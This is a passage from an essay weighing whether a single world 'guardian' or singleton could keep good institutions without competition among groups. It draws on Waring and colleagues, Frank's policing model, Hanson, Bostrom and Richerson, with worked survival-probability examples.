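Selection could therefore produce good global institutions only if many global societies competed, each in control of its own planet. "The problem is we have only one patch," Waring and colleagues write. Competition among today's societies doesn't help, because it strengthens cooperation within each society but works against cooperation between them. Waring and colleagues fear this competition could produce ever more aggressive powers fighting over a damaged planet.

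They also contrast nations with companies. The world has about 200 nations, with a generation time of about 250 years, and an estimated 300 million companies, which last less than 20 years on average. Over 1,000 years, that would mean about 800 national lifetimes and more than 15 billion company lifetimes, so companies should adapt much faster. But a country has some reason to conserve the farmland and water in its own territory, whereas a company can often move elsewhere. Selection among companies should therefore favour acquiring resources, even when this harms other people or causes harm later. Selection would have fewer world governments to act on than nations or companies. If each world government lasted 250 years, there would be four in 1,000 years, one after another.

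The evidence that selection is now pushing societies the wrong way is weak. Waring and colleagues show that countries with higher carbon emissions per person score higher on an index of health, education and income, and that corporations with more revenue emit more. But a rich country does not necessarily leave more copies of its institutions than a poor one. Waring and colleagues describe their theory as new and untested. Søgaard Jørgensen, Weinberger and Waring (2024), in *Evolution and sustainability*, call the "one planet problem" both important and controversial.

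The underlying logic is stronger, and biologists have already used it against the Gaia hypothesis. James Lovelock and Lynn Margulis proposed in the 1970s that living things and their surroundings together regulate the Earth, much as an animal regulates its body temperature. Animals can do this because their ancestors outcompeted others that did it less well. The Earth has never competed with other planets, so this kind of selection could not have given it that ability.

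Some defenders of Gaia reply that selection can act on a single system over time. Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues explain this idea, called persistence selection. An unstable arrangement collapses and another replaces it, until one happens to last. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fragile world orders last 100 years and stable ones 1,000, and that each collapse is equally likely to lead to either kind. In the long run, the world would spend about 91% of its time (1,000/1,100) under stable orders, even though no two orders ever competed.

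This is a poor substitute for competition among many wholes. In the example, the tenth world order is no more likely to be stable than the first, because nothing passes from one to the next. People would also have to survive every collapse. Waring and colleagues add that the process would be very slow and would have to overcome much faster selection among groups on the planet.

Persistence selection could also favour a dictatorship, since it favours whatever lasts. A post at Econlib (2005) describes how rival countries now make dictatorship harder to sustain. A totalitarian state needs loyal successors to its leaders, but it has to expose them to outside influences to keep up with freer countries, and those influences may weaken their loyalty. A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma because it would have no freer countries to keep up with.

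Robin Hanson thinks the world already has too few competing groups, even without a world government. In *Our Big Oops*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he writes that 300 years ago there were hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures, which have since merged into a few hundred national ones and then, at the top, into a single elite culture. Cultures now rarely die because of peace and wealth, so Hanson thinks the cultural drift he fears under competent government may already be well under way. He accepts that technology and business practices, which individuals can vary more easily, are improving at record rates.

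Hanson's own forecast suggests that rival groups still compete. He expects insular religious groups such as the Amish, who double in number every 20 years, to dominate the world within a few centuries. At that rate, a group would grow about 33,000-fold in 300 years. Hanson also counts a custom as harmful if it reduces a culture's long-run chance of surviving, and he suggests that democracy and leisure, which many people would want a guardian to protect, may be signs of the drift.

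### Policing when there is only one group

Frank's model of policing suggests that a guardian might struggle to keep its institutions even if people managed to create good ones. In that model, selection increases or reduces policing according to the sign of

*rz*(1 − *ca*) − *c*[1 − (1 − *a*)*z*]

where *r* is relatedness, *z* is selfishness, *a* is the amount of policing and *c* is its cost per unit. The part before the minus sign is the benefit of having less competition in one's group. The rest is what a member loses by policing.

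If there is only one group, none of the variation lies between groups, so *r* is 0. Frank's rule that *r* is 1/*n* in a group of *n* unrelated members doesn't apply, because it assumes a population of many groups. With *r* at 0, the expression becomes

−*c*[1 − (1 − *a*)*z*]

The part in square brackets is the group's output, so the expression is negative as long as policing has a cost and the group produces anything. Selection therefore reduces policing. This is an inference from Frank's published equation. He did not report it as a result or apply the model to a world government.

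In the earlier example, *c* was 0.2, and in a fully policed population with *r* at 0.4, selfishness evolved to about 1.9. The original expression then equals about 0.4, so selection maintains policing. With a single group, the expression equals −0.2.

Suppose a single group has 1,000 members, who all police fully and have a fitness of 0.8. A member that stops policing raises its own fitness to almost 1, about 25% more than the others'. Total policing falls by only 0.1%, and the harm affects everyone equally. The shirker's descendants therefore spread, and there is no better-policed group to displace them. Once policing has gone, selfishness evolves towards 1 − *r*, which is 1 here because *r* = 0, and at that level output is zero.

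The result applies only to police who give up some of their own fitness and gain no private advantage over others. A gene that suppresses a meiotic driver can spread because it escapes the driver's harm, and a tree wasp that eats another worker's egg can use the empty cell. States pay police officers out of taxes. A guardian could also reward its enforcers, but someone would have to check that they did the work, and that person would also be tempted to shirk.

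The model also assumes that successful behaviour spreads through reproduction. Human officials might instead copy colleagues who did less work without being punished, or they could notice the problem and stop it. The equation therefore can't predict how quickly a guardian would decay, or whether it would. But it shows that without the competition among groups that maintains enforcement in Frank's model, enforcement would need some other support.

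### An organism that could lose only once

Scott Alexander used cancer to argue for a Gardener that would stop destructive competition, but cancer also suggests an objection to having only one. If all the animals on Earth merged into a single organism, it might have an excellent immune system, and it would waste no energy fighting other animals, so it might defeat cancer far more reliably than any animal now does. But a single failure would end all animal life, whereas species now survive cancer because other animals remain when one dies.

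If a guardian has a 1% chance of failing fatally in any century, its chance of lasting 100 centuries is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Now suppose there are three independent groups, each with the same 1% chance of failing per century. If one or two fail, the survivors restore them before the next century begins. Civilization ends only if all three fail in the same century, which has a chance of 0.01³, or one in a million. The chance of lasting 100 centuries is then about 99.99%. Without restoration, the chance that at least one group would last that long is about 75%. In Hammerschmidt and colleagues' experiment with bacterial mats, replacing failed lines likewise prevented extinction.

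But independent groups can also destroy one another, so the table adds a chance that rivalry, for example through a war, wipes out all three at once.

| Chance per century that rivalry destroys all three groups | Chance that civilization lasts 100 centuries |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 90% |
| 0.5% | 61% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 2% | 13% |

A single guardian becomes safer than three rivals when the danger from rivalry reaches almost exactly 1% per century, the guardian's own chance of failure. A more reliable guardian would lower this threshold, to about 0.1% if its chance of failure were 0.1% per century.

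The calculation probably overstates the three groups' chance of lasting, because their failures would not be fully independent. The groups might use the same software or catch the same disease. If one failure in ten spread to both of the other groups, their chance of lasting 100 centuries would fall to about 74% even without war. Closed borders might prevent some spread, but could also make it harder for the groups to help one another recover.

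The comparison with an organism also overstates the danger of relying on a guardian, because people can outlive their government, as they did in western Europe after the fall of Rome. If people could rebuild after half of the guardian's failures, the chance of a permanent collapse would be 0.5% per century, and civilization would have a 61% chance of lasting 10,000 years.

Hanson has made a related argument on Overcoming Bias, comparing a world government to a person whose mood changes every month. To live for 83 years, that person must get through 1,000 months without a suicidal mood. One commenter supposed that a world government had the same yearly risk of destroying itself as a person has of suicide, 13.42 in 100,000. Its chance of surviving would then be 98.67% over 100 years but only 26.1% over 10,000, although the human suicide rate is no evidence of the risk for governments.

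Other commenters objected that elections and fixed terms slow changes in a government's mood. They also thought war between nations was a more likely cause of mass death. *Singleton*, a forum post on world government, likewise predicts that a single authority would reduce the risk of nuclear war, respond better to pandemics and make it possible to regulate dangerous technology. But it counts a stable tyranny with mass surveillance as an existential risk in its own right.

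The choice between one guardian and several rivals depends on two probabilities that we can't estimate from history, because no world government has ever existed and no war has yet destroyed civilization. Waring and colleagues cite a review in which human activity was the source of 15 of 18 global catastrophic risks, but rivalry may not cause all 15, and a guardian might make some of them worse.

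### Design in place of selection

Bostrom agrees that a singleton would escape selection from outside, but he sees this as the reason to have one, because it could then protect what people value without losing out to rivals. His view is compatible with the argument of Waring and colleagues because they mainly ask how good global institutions could arise, while he asks how such institutions could last.

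Bostrom accepts that a lasting singleton would also have to control selection inside itself, regulating its internal affairs so that no challenge to its constitution could arise. He thinks it could still allow experiments with new ways of life and intervene later if one became dangerous. He also suggests that advanced beings might be able to commit themselves permanently to an alliance, perhaps by using technology to inspect and control their motives. Enforcers who had committed themselves this way would not be tempted to shirk.

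Exact copying could have a similar effect, because selection can erode policing only if enforcers differ in how much they police. Bostrom suggests both error-checking and encryption. If each check on a new copy misses one error in 1,000, four independent checks would together miss only one in a trillion. Encryption could ensure that almost any random change would destroy a self-copying machine instead of altering it.

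A guardian could copy its enforcers more reliably than any body copies its cells, but even perfect copies can change as they learn, and exact copying preserves any mistakes in the original design. Selection could improve animals' defences against cancer only because animals varied. If a guardian eliminated variation among its enforcers, people or machines would have to find its mistakes and correct them deliberately.

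Richerson, Boyd and Efferson (2024), in *Agentic processes in cultural evolution*, think deliberate correction is the best hope for solving global problems. They distinguish blind natural selection from "agentic" forces, in which people choose what to invent, copy or change. After the world wars, for example, governments created the League of Nations and the United Nations to prevent more wars, with partial success. They write that in reality "we are presumably on our own", whereas in science fiction competition between planets might solve global problems, though the losers would suffer terribly.

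They also describe mathematical models of population, technology and natural resources in which nobody plans for society as a whole. In the more complex of these models, the most common stable outcome is that humans disappear. This is a reason not to rely on unplanned change, though it does not show that planning would work.

Design also has a weakness. Richerson and colleagues compare institutional change to a majority vote in which powerful people's votes count for more. If 70% of people want a reform but hold only 40% of the power, nothing happens. They think this is why the fossil fuel industry and its supporters have been able to block all but gradual action on climate change, although polls suggest that most citizens want action. A guardian would hold a great deal of power, so it could block reforms for much longer. Design can therefore replace selection only if people outside the guardian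 keep enough power to change the guardian.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty behind the phase-out of ozone-destroying chemicals, is the best evidence that design can work on a global scale. Waring and colleagues grant that this treaty and others arose without a major transition. Solving an environmental problem takes much less cooperation than becoming a single organism, since nobody has to give up reproducing. The countries remained rivals, and the treaty gave them a reason to join by restricting trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out.

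This seems to refute any claim that competing nations can't create effective global institutions, but it is weaker evidence that they could create a guardian. Industry could replace most ozone-destroying chemicals at a moderate cost, whereas giving up fossil fuels affects almost every part of an economy, and giving up weapons could leave a country defenceless. Waring and colleagues recommend tackling the most urgent global problem first, which they think is climate change, then moving on to the next. Countries could do this without giving any single authority permanent control.

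They also want to use peaceful competition to support cooperation, for example through carbon taxes or tariffs that reward companies and countries for reducing emissions. A guardian could run contests among regions, or among its own agencies, and copy whatever worked best. But it would set the rules and judge the results, and it could not compete itself without accepting a rival.
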